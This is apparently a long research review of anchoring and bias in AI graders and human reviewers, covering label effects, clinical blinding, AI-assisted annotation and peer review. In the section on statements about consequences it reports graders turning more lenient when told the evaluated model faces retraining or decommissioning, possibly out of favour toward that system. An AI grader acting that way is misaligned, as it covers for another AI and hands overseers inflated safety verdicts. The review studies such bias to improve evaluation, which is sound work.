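The closest test used other people's opinions instead of the developer's. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CALM, a framework for testing AI graders for twelve biases. Six models compared pairs of answers, then compared them again after the researchers changed the prompt or one of the answers. One change added a statement that most people preferred a particular answer. Another added an irrelevant remark, such as that the author of one answer loves eating pasta. The researchers also repeated the comparison with nothing changed, because models sometimes give different verdicts on the same prompt.

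The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same.

| Grader | Nothing changed | Irrelevant remark | Majority opinion | Fake citation in an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 71.3% | 68.8% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 72.9% | 63.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 79.0% | 79.1% | 78.7% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 69.0% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 87.8% | 61.0% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 78.5% | 71.0% | 77.9% |

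Claude 3.5 rarely changed its verdicts after an irrelevant remark but changed 39 percent of them when told what the majority thought. GPT-4o changed its verdicts equally often in both cases, so it may have been reacting more to the presence of an extra sentence than to its content. These figures count changes in either direction, so they don't show how often a grader switched to the majority's view. The size of the majority made little difference, although a larger majority should have been more convincing if the graders were treating it as evidence.

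Ye and colleagues also told graders that an answer was a refined version of an earlier one, which might lead them to expect something better. Average scores rose by 0.09 to 0.17 points for four models, but fell by 0.24 for GPT-4o and 0.29 for ChatGPT. The graders could also see the original answer, so the contrast between the two texts may have affected their scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues used a revision note without showing the earlier draft, which tests the label's effect more directly.

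### Why a good prediction can still spoil a test

A developer's prediction can be informative. Suppose developers who expect a new version to be better are right 80 percent of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1 in its favor. A grader then compares the two versions' answers and finds evidence that favors the old version by 2 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 2 to 1 that the new version is better, so the grader is more likely to be right if it votes for the new version.

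If the evidence from the answers is never stronger than 2 to 1, this grader will vote for the new version every time. Each vote is the best available guess, but the evaluation could not have shown that the developer was wrong. Hiding a prediction is therefore more important than hiding an earlier score, because the prediction is the claim the developer wants to test, while an earlier score is at least based on someone's reading of an answer.

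### Labels of origin and age

*The Silent Judge* tested whether labels giving a response's date or author affect graders' verdicts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each compared 100 pairs of long answers to questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. Both preferred responses dated 2025 to those dated 1950. They also favored responses attributed to an expert, followed by those attributed to a human, a language model and an unknown author, in that order. Both kinds of label influenced GPT-4o more than Gemini, and verdicts on creative texts more than verdicts on long answers.

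A true label could help a grader judge answers to the questions, because experts make fewer factual mistakes and an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. A date is much weaker evidence of a story's quality, yet the labels had more influence on the story verdicts. That may be because stories are harder to judge, but the difficulty doesn't make a date more informative.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that people and AI models both favoured texts attributed to a human when judging literary style. The original labels credited one text to Queneau, a celebrated author, and the other to GPT-4, so Queneau's fame could have explained the result. But the AI judges showed a similar bias when the labels were only "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and even when the labels credited the AI text to "an award-winning AI".

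The names of AI models seem to matter less. When Ye and colleagues attached well-known model names to the answers, 83.5 to 87.7 percent of verdicts stayed the same, only slightly fewer than when they changed nothing.

More recent models still respond to labels. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three models score the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10, changing only the file name in the prompt. The file name either gave no author or attributed the document to a person (Sergey or Chen) or an AI model (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini). Each model scored each document 152 times under each file name, for 10,944 scores in total.

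| Grader | AI author, compared with Sergey or no author | Chen, compared with Sergey | Largest gap between two labels on one document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.12 | −0.05 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.68 |

The average effects are small partly because larger effects on individual documents cancel out. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher when the file name credited Claude than when it credited a rival model, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. Because the label raises some scores and lowers others, a developer couldn't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount and would have to test every document.

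The comparison between Chen and Sergey follows up an experiment by Germani and Spitale (2025), who, according to Popov, found a bias against sources labeled as Chinese. Popov found an average penalty of at most 0.05 points. Again, the average is misleading, because Gemini 4 Argon scored the exam answer 0.24 points higher with Chen's name than with Sergey's, and the book extract 0.35 points lower.

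The effect of a name also depends on how the text reaches the grader. When Popov sent his prompts through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Claude's name raised the exam answer's score from 3.56 to 4.25. When he sent the same text through Claude's own software, the scores were 5.57 without a name and 5.58 with Claude's. With an uploaded file, they were 4.77 and 4.49. A developer therefore can't assume that a result from one pipeline will hold in another.

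Telling a model that it is grading its own work has a more consistent effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. Because the models didn't write the sentences, they couldn't recognize their own sets by writing style. The researchers then matched each model's sets with other models' sets that it had scored about equally without knowing who picked them. They showed the model every set twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

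Sets labeled as the model's own work averaged about 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, and sets with the other label averaged about 4.5, regardless of who had actually chosen them. All ten models showed this preference. The labels didn't name any model, so reputation can't explain it. Popov found no consistent preference of this kind, perhaps because a file name ending in "from_Claude" is a much weaker hint than "your own".

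### Statements about consequences

Gupta and colleagues assembled 1,520 responses, most of them to prompts from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard. The pool was split equally among good answers, refusals, openly harmful responses and responses with subtler flaws, such as one that explained which household chemicals react dangerously but left out the safety advice. Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 each judged every response under four framings: no stakes, retraining, decommissioning and wider deployment. This produced 18,240 judgments.

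The table shows the share of borderline responses that each grader called unsafe with no stakes stated, and how many percentage points that share changed under each of the other framings.

| Benchmark | Grader | No stakes | Retraining | Decommissioning | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| HarmBench | DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
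| HarmBench | DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |
| WildGuard | Qwen2.5-72B | 41.3% | 0.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| WildGuard | DeepSeek-R1 | 34.9% | −1.5 | −6.5 | +2.4 |
| WildGuard | DeepSeek-V3 | 43.3% | −2.7 | −3.3 | −4.0 |

The largest drop was 9.8 points, with DeepSeek-R1 labeling about 15 fewer of 150 responses unsafe. The average drop was 5.9 points on HarmBench but only 1.3 on WildGuard.

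Gupta and colleagues conclude that graders are consistently more lenient when they know the stakes. They divide the results from the two safety benchmarks into 72 cells, one for each combination of grader, benchmark, response type and framing, and report leniency in 58 of them. That count includes cells with no change, but their full results give only 56 such cells. The share of responses called unsafe fell in 46 cells, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. In six of the 10 unchanged cells, the share couldn't have fallen because Qwen2.5-72B already called no refusals unsafe.

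On HarmBench there were 30 drops and 3 rises, but on WildGuard there were 16 drops and 13 rises. The cells also aren't independent, because all three framings share a baseline. If a grader was unusually strict in the baseline run, all three framings would appear to make it more lenient. The paper reports average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points for each grader and framing across the two benchmarks, but averaging its full results gives only 0.3 to 2.6 points.

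Some drops in unsafe verdicts made grading more accurate. Without stakes in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B called 10 percent of the good HarmBench answers unsafe, and each framing lowered that to 7.3 percent. On MT-Bench's ordinary questions, the share of flawed answers that DeepSeek-V3 called unsafe fell by up to 12.5 points, but the share of refusals it called unsafe rose by up to 11.3 points. General leniency wouldn't produce both changes.

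The researchers expected the prospect of deployment to make graders stricter, but it mostly made them more lenient. They suggest that the models may have learned a habit of avoiding conflict in training. A simpler possible explanation is that the graders favor the evaluated system. In all three framings, a high score is good for that system because it prevents retraining or shutdown or brings in more users, so a grader that favored the system would be lenient every time. Testing this would require a framing in which a high score is bad for the system.

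It's also possible that the verdicts shifted because text was added to the prompt, not because of the stakes it described. The baseline system prompt described the grader only as a helpful AI assistant, while the others added a block headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" describing the evaluation's purpose and consequences. None of them contained a neutral sentence of similar length, such as one saying how long the developer would store the results. This control is essential because a remark about pasta was enough to change verdicts in Ye and colleagues' experiment. Without it, the study shows that graders can react to such a block of text, but not that they react to what happens to the system they are grading.

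### A search that found no mention of the stakes

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for terms that would suggest the model had considered the stakes, such as "retrain", "decommission", "millions of users", "production" and "consequence". They report no matches in 4,560 judgments.

If this is correct, searching the reasoning for those terms would not have revealed the framing's influence. That doesn't show that the model considered the stakes without mentioning them. Written reasoning can omit things that affected the verdict, but if any extra text would have had the same effect, there was no reasoning about the stakes to omit.

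A result of exactly zero is also suspicious. "Consequence" and "production" are ordinary words in discussions of dangerous requests, so thousands of judgments should have produced some accidental matches. The search may not have processed the reasoning correctly. Some of DeepSeek-R1's output seems to be missing, since its MT-Bench results cover only 9 to 13 of the 80 responses in each cell that the paper lists. The researchers could test the search by adding "decommission" to a few reasoning samples and checking whether it finds them. They could also read some of the reasoning themselves.

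Ye and colleagues found that graders' explanations gave citations, even fake ones, as a reason for preferring an answer, but never mentioned refinement as a reason for a higher score. Perhaps graders mention a cue only when it sounds like a respectable reason. If so, a developer who finds no mention of a less respectable cue has little evidence that it didn't affect the score.

### When clinical assessors know the treatment

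*Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* describes the Rosenthal effect, the human tendency to find what one expects. In this effect, investigators who are looking for a particular response interpret results as showing it, even when it is absent.

Clinical trials provide some of the best measurements of this bias. The person who judges whether a wound has healed or a patient can walk better may know who received the new treatment. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, analyzed 21 trials with 4,391 patients in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome. For each type of assessor, they calculated an odds ratio, the odds of failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. The unblinded assessors' ratios were on average 36 percent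 lower than the blinded assessors' (95 percent interval 4 to 57 percent), which made the treatment look better.

The unblinded assessors were more lenient than the blinded ones, especially toward patients who had received the new treatment. They recorded 18 percent fewer failures in the control groups and 35 percent fewer in the treated groups.

Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78 percent of patients in the median trial, and changing the verdicts on 3 percent of patients would typically have removed the bias. Suppose a trial has 100 treated patients and 100 controls, and blinded assessors find 40 failures among the treated and 50 among the controls. The odds ratio is (40/60) / (50/50), or 0.67. If unblinded assessors count six of the treated failures as successes and otherwise agree, the ratio falls 23 percent to (34/66) / (50/50), or 0.52, even though the assessors agree on 97 percent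 of patients.

Reviews of other kinds of outcome found similar biases. For outcomes measured on a scale, such as the severity of an illness, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* cites a finding that unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014) compared how quickly events occurred in the two groups and found an exaggeration of 27 percent.

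These assessors knew which treatment each patient had received, and that was enough to create an expectation. Most of them probably didn't need to be told which treatment the investigators hoped would do better. One of the 21 trials suggests that the expectation matters more than which treatment is new. It compared a new oral drug with an established intravenous form of the same drug, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues think the bias probably favored the established form.

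However, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) found no average bias when it compared unblinded trials with blinded ones. It examined 142 meta-analyses covering 1,153 trials. In the 46 meta-analyses with subjective outcomes judged by an observer, the unblinded trials' odds ratios were on average 1.01 times the blinded trials' (interval 0.86 to 1.18). A ratio below 1 would have meant that unblinded trials exaggerated the benefits.

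That result deserves weight, but comparing separate trials is a less direct test. Trials with blinded assessors may differ from other trials in many ways, including size and care, and investigators may be more likely to use blinding where they expect bias. Comparing two assessors of the same patients avoids most of these problems. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate for comparisons within the same patients and low for comparisons between separate trials.

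Still, 36 percent isn't a reliable forecast for any particular trial. The 21 trials mostly tested surgery or other procedures and had highly subjective outcomes, and their results varied widely. In six of them, unblinded assessors were no more optimistic about the treatment than blinded ones.

Developers can copy the stronger design by giving the same answers to blind and informed graders, which would also fill the gap in the research on stated predictions. Each grader would score answers from two versions of a system, with the name "new version" assigned at random. The prompt would say that the developer expects the new version to do better or worse, or it would include a neutral statement of the same length. The developer should check each version's scores separately, because informed graders might be more generous to both. A small bias could decide the comparison. If each version has 100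 answers and 60 of them deserve to pass, changing six of the new version's verdicts from fail to pass would turn a tie into a 66 to 60 win.

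## Whether human reviewers are anchored by AI suggestions and earlier reviews

Developers often test AI graders against human labels. They can save effort by asking people to correct an AI's labels instead of labeling from scratch, but those people then see the AI's verdict before forming their own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* that people in this position kept most of the AI's suggestions.

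### Seven thousand annotations

In the experiment, 410 crowdworkers made more than 7,000 annotations. Most of them read excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and decided which of 20 themes each excerpt contained. Five people annotated each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

A control group worked unaided. The other groups saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested, in one of three forms:

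- a list headed "Suggested tags"
- the same list, with a heading that disclosed it came from AI
- an answer form with the suggested themes already highlighted

In the control group, a majority of annotators chose 40 percent of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested for the same excerpts. In the groups that saw the suggestions, a majority chose 81 to 87 percent. The share chosen by all five annotators rose from 8 percent to between 28 and 38 percent, and was highest with the highlighted form.

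The suggestions didn't save time. Unaided annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt on average, while those shown suggestions took 66 to 79, though they also had to rate the suggestions. Annotators shown suggestions felt more confident than unaided ones and failed simple comprehension checks about as often, so they weren't just clicking through.

The shift was large enough to change a reader's conclusions about the conversations. Unaided annotators found people basing their vaccination decisions on data in 4 excerpts. Annotators who saw the plain list found this motive in 19, which made it as common as wanting to get back to normal.

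### A model tested on labels it helped to write

Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of human labels to test GPT-4. Their measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that people also gave) with recall (the share of people's labels that the model also gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same GPT-4 labels had an average F1 of 0.47 against labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The largest increase was on health education and support from community organizations, where F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar increase, from 0.44 to 0.79, when annotators saw its suggestions instead.

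Scoring a model against labels from people who saw its suggestions is circular, because the answer key contains some of the model's own answers. Suppose a model applies a theme to 20 excerpts and unaided people also apply it to 20, but only 8 excerpts are in both sets. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.40. If people see the suggestions first, they might accept 8 of the 12 excerpts that only the model had labelled, and drop 6 of the 12 that only they had labelled. They now have 22 labels, 16 of them shared with the model. Precision is 0.80, recall is 0.73 and F1 is 0.76, although the model hasn't improved. If people accepted every suggestion and added nothing, F1 would be 1 however bad the model was.

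Taking a majority vote of five people doesn't solve this, because all five saw the same suggestions.

AI-assisted labels also bias comparisons between models. GPT-4 and Llama scored nearly the same on the unaided labels, but GPT-4-assisted labels would favor GPT-4. They would probably raise Llama's score as well, since the two models agreed with each other (an F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with unaided people.

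Some of the increase may be genuine, since crowdworkers looking for 20 themes will miss some, and a suggestion can help them notice a theme that is there. The experiment had no expert labels, so it can't show how many of the accepted suggestions were right. A developer with only AI-assisted labels similarly can't tell whether a high F1 score reflects a good model or annotators who went along with the suggestions.

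### When the AI's label is worth following

Professional assessors also move towards an AI's labels, and there is some evidence that they should. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) employs assessors for TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. In 2024, some of them judged whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence written by an AI system. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) report in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* that assessors gave the same label as GPT-4o 56 percent of the time when they could not see its label and 72 percent when they could.

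Assessors would produce this increase, from 0.56 to 0.72, if they copied GPT-4o's label 36 percent of the time and otherwise judged as before (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.56 ≈ 0.72). But the two conditions covered different topics, 22 in one and 14 in the other, so easier topics could explain part of the increase.

Another person judged 537 of the disagreements without seeing either label, and agreed with GPT-4o in just over half of them and with the NIST assessor in about a third. Some assessors had overlooked a supporting statement in the middle of a passage, a mistake that someone might catch after seeing a contrary label. However, the check covered only disagreements, so it missed any case where an assessor accepted a wrong label from GPT-4o.

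Other NIST assessors graded passages for relevance to a search query. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) used these grades to rank 77 submissions from competing teams, then compared the rankings with those based on GPT-4o's grades. The table gives the rank correlations.

| What assessors saw | Topics | Correlation within a topic | Correlation after averaging topics |
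|---|---|---|---|
| All passages, no AI grades | 27 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Passages that GPT-4o hadn't rejected, no AI grades | 29 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Passages that GPT-4o hadn't rejected, with its grades | 30 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The middle row is a useful control because removing the passages that GPT-4o rejected could bring the rankings closer even if no assessor was anchored. Showing assessors the grades seems to have added 0.10 within topics, although each condition again had its own topics. Showing the grades made no visible difference to the overall ranking of submissions. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that having people edit AI grades had no obvious benefit over using the AI grades alone, at least for ranking systems.

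Doctors' diagnoses are a better test of accuracy. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US clinicians written cases based on real patients. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. Clinicians averaged 75 percent with ordinary reference sources, 85 percent when they saw an AI's opinion first, and 82 percent when they answered first and could revise after seeing it. The AI alone scored at least as well as either assisted group, so moving towards its answers was a good policy.

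The difference between clinicians who answered first and those who saw the AI first was not significant. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.7 points in favor of answering first to 7.6 points in favor of seeing the AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, which was a significant difference.

Answering first kept the clinicians from being anchored by the AI, but it unexpectedly made the AI's second opinion less independent. Clinicians pasted their own answers into the AI system along with the case, and the AI followed them, even though it had been instructed to analyze the case independently first. In a sample of cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI wasn't given them.

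Two studies from 2026 also found that people were more accurate with AI help. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians offered a correct diagnosis in 65 percent of consultations without AI and 75 percent with it. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers classified exam questions by the kind of thinking they required. The teachers tended to follow the suggestions of a model that was 95 percent accurate, and their classifications became more accurate.

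People can also give AI suggestions too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average because the radiologists underweighted them. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves, a form of double counting. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that fact-checkers responded too little to AI predictions but put in less effort when the AI was confident. An AI suggestion can therefore weaken a person's own judgment even when the person underweights the suggestion.

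### Teachers and a wrong mark

These gains depended on AI systems that were usually right. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested what happens when the suggestion is wrong. They gave teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a mark that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient, and said the mark came from either an AI or a person. The teachers then gave their own mark.

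Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 teachers took part. In the harsh version, teachers were shown a mark of 5, although they could work out from five ticks and crosses that the fair mark was 8. When the 5 was attributed to a person, the teachers' own marks still fell 1.38 points short of the fair mark on average, or 46 percent of the distance between the two. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that this gap was 22 percent larger when the mark was attributed to AI, which would make it about 1.7 points, or 56 percent of the distance.

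Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on the AI label. Some of it may have been carelessness, since the median teacher finished the survey in 7.2 minutes and no real students were affected. But human reviewers who work through thousands of AI grades may not take much more care over each one.

### Reviewers who had to correct their own scores

Peer review of scientific papers offers contrary evidence. At many computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and may then change their scores. Authors often complain that reviewers barely change them. In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024) tested whether reviewers stick to their first scores after the reason for those scores is gone.

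The experimenters wrote a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated figure, and recruited 108 researchers, mostly PhD students, to review it. The control group saw the animation, in which a rating rose from 2.21 to 2.63. The other group saw only a frozen frame, in which it rose to 2.23. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault and asked them to reload the page. They then saw the full animation and could revise their reviews.

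The design is clever because it uses a technical fault. If the authors had corrected a mistake of their own, a reviewer could reasonably have marked them down for carelessness. Nobody could blame the authors for a frozen figure, so reviewers who weren't anchored should have ended up with the same scores as the control group. Liu and colleagues also told participants that the study was about new media in papers, so that they wouldn't guess its purpose.

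The main measure, A, is the probability that a randomly chosen control score is higher than a randomly chosen revised score, with ties counting as half. For example, if the control scores are 6 and 7 and the revised scores are 5 and 6, the control score is higher in three of the four possible pairs and equal in one, so A is 3.5 / 4, or 0.875. If the groups score alike, A is 0.5. Anchoring would raise A above 0.5 by keeping revised scores too low.

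| | Overall score (1–10) | Score for the evidence (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean before the correction | 5.52 | 1.91 |
| Mean after the correction | 5.91 | 2.39 |
| Control group's mean | 6.04 | 2.35 |
| A before the correction | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| A after the correction | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 95 percent interval for A after the correction | 0.40 to 0.61 | 0.38 to 0.59 |

After the correction, neither result provides significant evidence of anchoring (p = 0.61 for both). But the experiment could have missed a large effect, since the overall scores don't rule out even complete anchoring. If no reviewer had changed the overall score, A would have stayed at 0.59, which is inside the interval of 0.40 to 0.61.

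The evidence scores are more informative. Complete anchoring would have left A at 0.64, above the interval's upper limit of 0.59. But reviewers could still have kept about two thirds of the original gap, so an effect as strong as the wheel of fortune's, with an index of 0.36, could easily have gone undetected.

On average, reviewers closed about three quarters of the gap in the overall score and all of the gap in the evidence score, though the intervals allow for more anchoring than these averages suggest. They closed this much even though 39 of the 54 left their overall score unchanged, so a low rate of revision at a real conference doesn't prove that reviewers are anchored. Among the 13 who had little confidence in their reviews, revised scores tended to stay below the control group's (A = 0.63), but 13 reviewers are too few to support a conclusion.

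### Who speaks first in a discussion

In *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger trial at a real conference, the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. They tested whether the first reviewer to speak in a discussion sways the decision. The trial covered 1,544 borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed. For about half of the papers, chosen at random, the organizers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and then asked the most negative one to contribute. For the rest, they reversed the order.

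Reviewers didn't always comply, but enough did to make the two groups clearly different. The most positive reviewer opened 53 percent of discussions in the first group and 9 percent in the second. The reviewers who opened discussions had given average initial scores of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 6.

The conference accepted 21 percent of papers assigned a positive opener and 25 percent of those assigned a negative one, the opposite of what we would expect if the first speaker swayed the others. The difference could be chance (p = 0.10), and the 95 percent interval for the effect of assigning a positive opener runs from 8 points lower to 1 point higher. Because the requests changed the opener for only about 44 percent of papers, actually having a positive opener could raise acceptance by somewhat more than 1 point, but probably by no more than 2 or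 3. This is much stronger evidence against an effect than the experiment with the frozen figure.

The trial shows that the order of speaking made little difference, but it didn't test whether seeing other people's scores does. Reviewers had already submitted independent scores and could read one another's reviews before anybody spoke, so they learned little new from hearing the first speaker's view.

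Reviewers clearly did influence one another. Those who opened the discussion with a positive view lowered their scores, those who opened with a negative view raised theirs, and the spread of scores shrank by about the same amount in both groups. Stelmakh and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which discussion increased agreement within a group but not between two groups discussing the same submission. A shared anchor would produce this pattern, but so could ordinary persuasion within each group.

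### Why some anchors pull harder

The results probably differ partly because the anchors came from different sources. Annotators and teachers saw somebody else's answer, which they could treat as advice, while Liu and colleagues' reviewers had only their own earlier score and knew exactly why it was out of date. Liu and colleagues mention another experiment in which 47 percent of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious colleagues. In their own experiment, only 28 percent of reviewers changed the overall score when the paper's main result improved. The experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but reviewers who hold on to their own scores can evidently still change them after seeing other people's.

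Ambiguity probably contributes as well. When NIST assessors could see GPT-4o's label, they agreed with it more often overall. But the share of cases in which GPT-4o found full support and the assessor found none stayed about the same, at 5.9 percent without the label and 6.3 percent with it. The label seems to have influenced assessors more in close cases than in cases where they had a firm opinion.

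The other experiments fit this explanation less well. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, GPT-4's largest gains were mostly on themes where it had started low and had the most room to rise. The suggestions closed 70 percent of the distance to a perfect F1 on health education, but 83 percent on mistrust of vaccines, where GPT-4 already agreed fairly well with unaided people. The teachers' task was hardly ambiguous, but many of them still didn't do the subtraction, and clear evidence doesn't protect reviewers who don't look at it.

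Professional expertise may not be enough to make people check an AI's judgment against the evidence. Digital Health Insights describes experiments in which an AI system wrongly sorted fictitious patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. Doctors kept believing the classification after seeing results that contradicted it, and seemed no better at spotting the error than lay people in an earlier study.

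The studies also used different kinds of anchor. A highlighted theme or a mark of 5 is a complete answer, and accepting it takes no work. In Stelmakh and colleagues' trial, the opening message was one of several conflicting opinions, so a reviewer who wanted to defer still had to choose whom to defer to. Telling annotators that suggestions came from AI made little difference, and they accepted most of them either way, but telling teachers made them less likely to correct a harsh mark.

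### Outside reviewers of safety reports

An outside reviewer of a developer's finished safety report is in a position more like the teachers' than the conference reviewers'. The reviewer receives someone else's complete answer, such as a conclusion that a model is very unlikely to sabotage its overseers, along with evidence that the developer has selected and arranged. That evidence is also much more open to interpretation than five ticks and crosses.

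Some differences should weaken anchoring in safety reviews. The reviewer's job is to look for weaknesses, and the developer has an obvious interest in a favorable conclusion, so a skeptical reviewer may give that conclusion little weight or even lean the other way. A reviewer with days to spend on the evidence can also check far more of it than a teacher with a few minutes. Applying the teachers' 46 percent to safety reviews would therefore be a mistake.

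Even moderate anchoring would cause reviewers to miss more flawed reports. Suppose reviewers working independently would object to half of all flawed reports, but reading the conclusion first leads them to accept it without a proper check 30 percent of the time. They would then object to only 35 percent of flawed reports. They would also object to fewer sound reports, so they would agree with developers more often while catching fewer problems.

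A developer could measure how much a report's conclusions anchor reviewers by removing them from the copies given to a randomly chosen group. Both groups would see the same methods and results, and would estimate the risk before discussing it with anyone. The developer could also plant a few known errors, as Goulas and colleagues did with the marks, and compare how many each group catches. If each report has only a handful of reviewers, the comparison would need many reports, or many reviewers working on short extracts.

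## Which safeguards reduce the pull, and what they cost

A developer can ask a grader to ignore an anchor, change the order in which the grader works, or control what the grader sees. Asking is the easiest but has worked least well. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two instructions on GPT-4.1, a warning and a request for step-by-step reasoning. Neither reduced the average effect of a prior score, but the warning protected the model from wrong labels.

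### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

In the scoring test, GPT-4.1 graded a single summarization answer 100 times with no metadata and 100 times with each of four prior scores (1, 2, 3 and 3.9). The researchers then repeated the test with a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes, and again with an instruction to analyze each criterion separately before scoring. The table also gives the extra cost in tokens, the units of text that developers pay for.

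| Instruction | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Shift | Change per point of prior score | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | +0.267 | |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 | 6.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | +0.506 | 17.7% |

With the warning, the metadata still lowered the grade by nearly half a point, almost regardless of the prior score. The fitted slopes imply that, without a warning, a prior score of 1 lowered the grade by about 0.82 points and a prior score of 3.9 lowered it by about 0.05. With the warning, the implied reductions were about 0.45 and 0.47. The warning therefore reduced the harm from very low prior scores but increased it for prior scores near the pass mark, and the average hardly changed.

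The remaining shift may be a reaction to the earlier draft's failure. The warning also raised the grade without metadata by about a quarter of a point, perhaps because it included an instruction for GPT-4.1 to judge only by the rubric. If that grade had stayed at 4.245, the shift would have been 0.20. But a pipeline that uses the same prompt for first drafts and revisions would still grade a revision 0.46 points lower than an equally good first draft.

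Step-by-step reasoning nearly doubled the effect of the prior score's size. Selective search would produce this result, because a grader that expects faults will find more of them the longer it looks. The test used only one answer and one model, so the result may not hold for others.

The warning worked better on the compliance messages. Kapetanovic and colleagues repeated both parts of that experiment with each instruction. The table gives their results as the number of messages GPT-4.1 classified correctly, converted from percentages.

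| Instruction | 222 classifier errors, label hidden | 222 classifier errors, label shown | 219 other messages, label hidden | 219 other messages, label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 25 | 167 | 150 |
| Warning | 66 | 50 | 163 | 163 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 82 | 50 | 149 | 137 |

On the 219 messages that the old classifier had labeled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label lowered its accuracy by 7.76 percentage points without the warning. With the warning, accuracy did not fall, but the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6, so some harm may remain. Even with the warning, GPT-4.1 switched from the right answer to the planted label in seven cases, which were offset by gains on other messages. On the classifier's real mistakes, which were more plausible than the planted ones, GPT-4.1 made 16 fewer corrections when it saw the label, even with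 the warning.

Across both groups, GPT-4.1 judged 213 messages correctly when it saw a wrong label with the warning, and 215 when it saw neither. For this task, the warning worked nearly as well as removing the label. It may have worked better here because a wrong label mainly suggests a particular answer, whereas a failing score also suggests that something is wrong with the draft.

However, every label in the experiment was wrong, so ignoring them could not hurt GPT-4.1's accuracy. Where earlier labels are usually right, a warning that works would also stop the grader from using good evidence. Developers should test the warning on a realistic mix of right and wrong labels.

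Reasoning had mixed effects even with the labels hidden. It helped GPT-4.1 correct 34 more of the classifier's errors but made it misjudge 18 more of the other messages.

### Other remedies for numerical anchoring

Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of remedies on their trivia questions, using two small models. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model was anchored.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
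|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Ask the model to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
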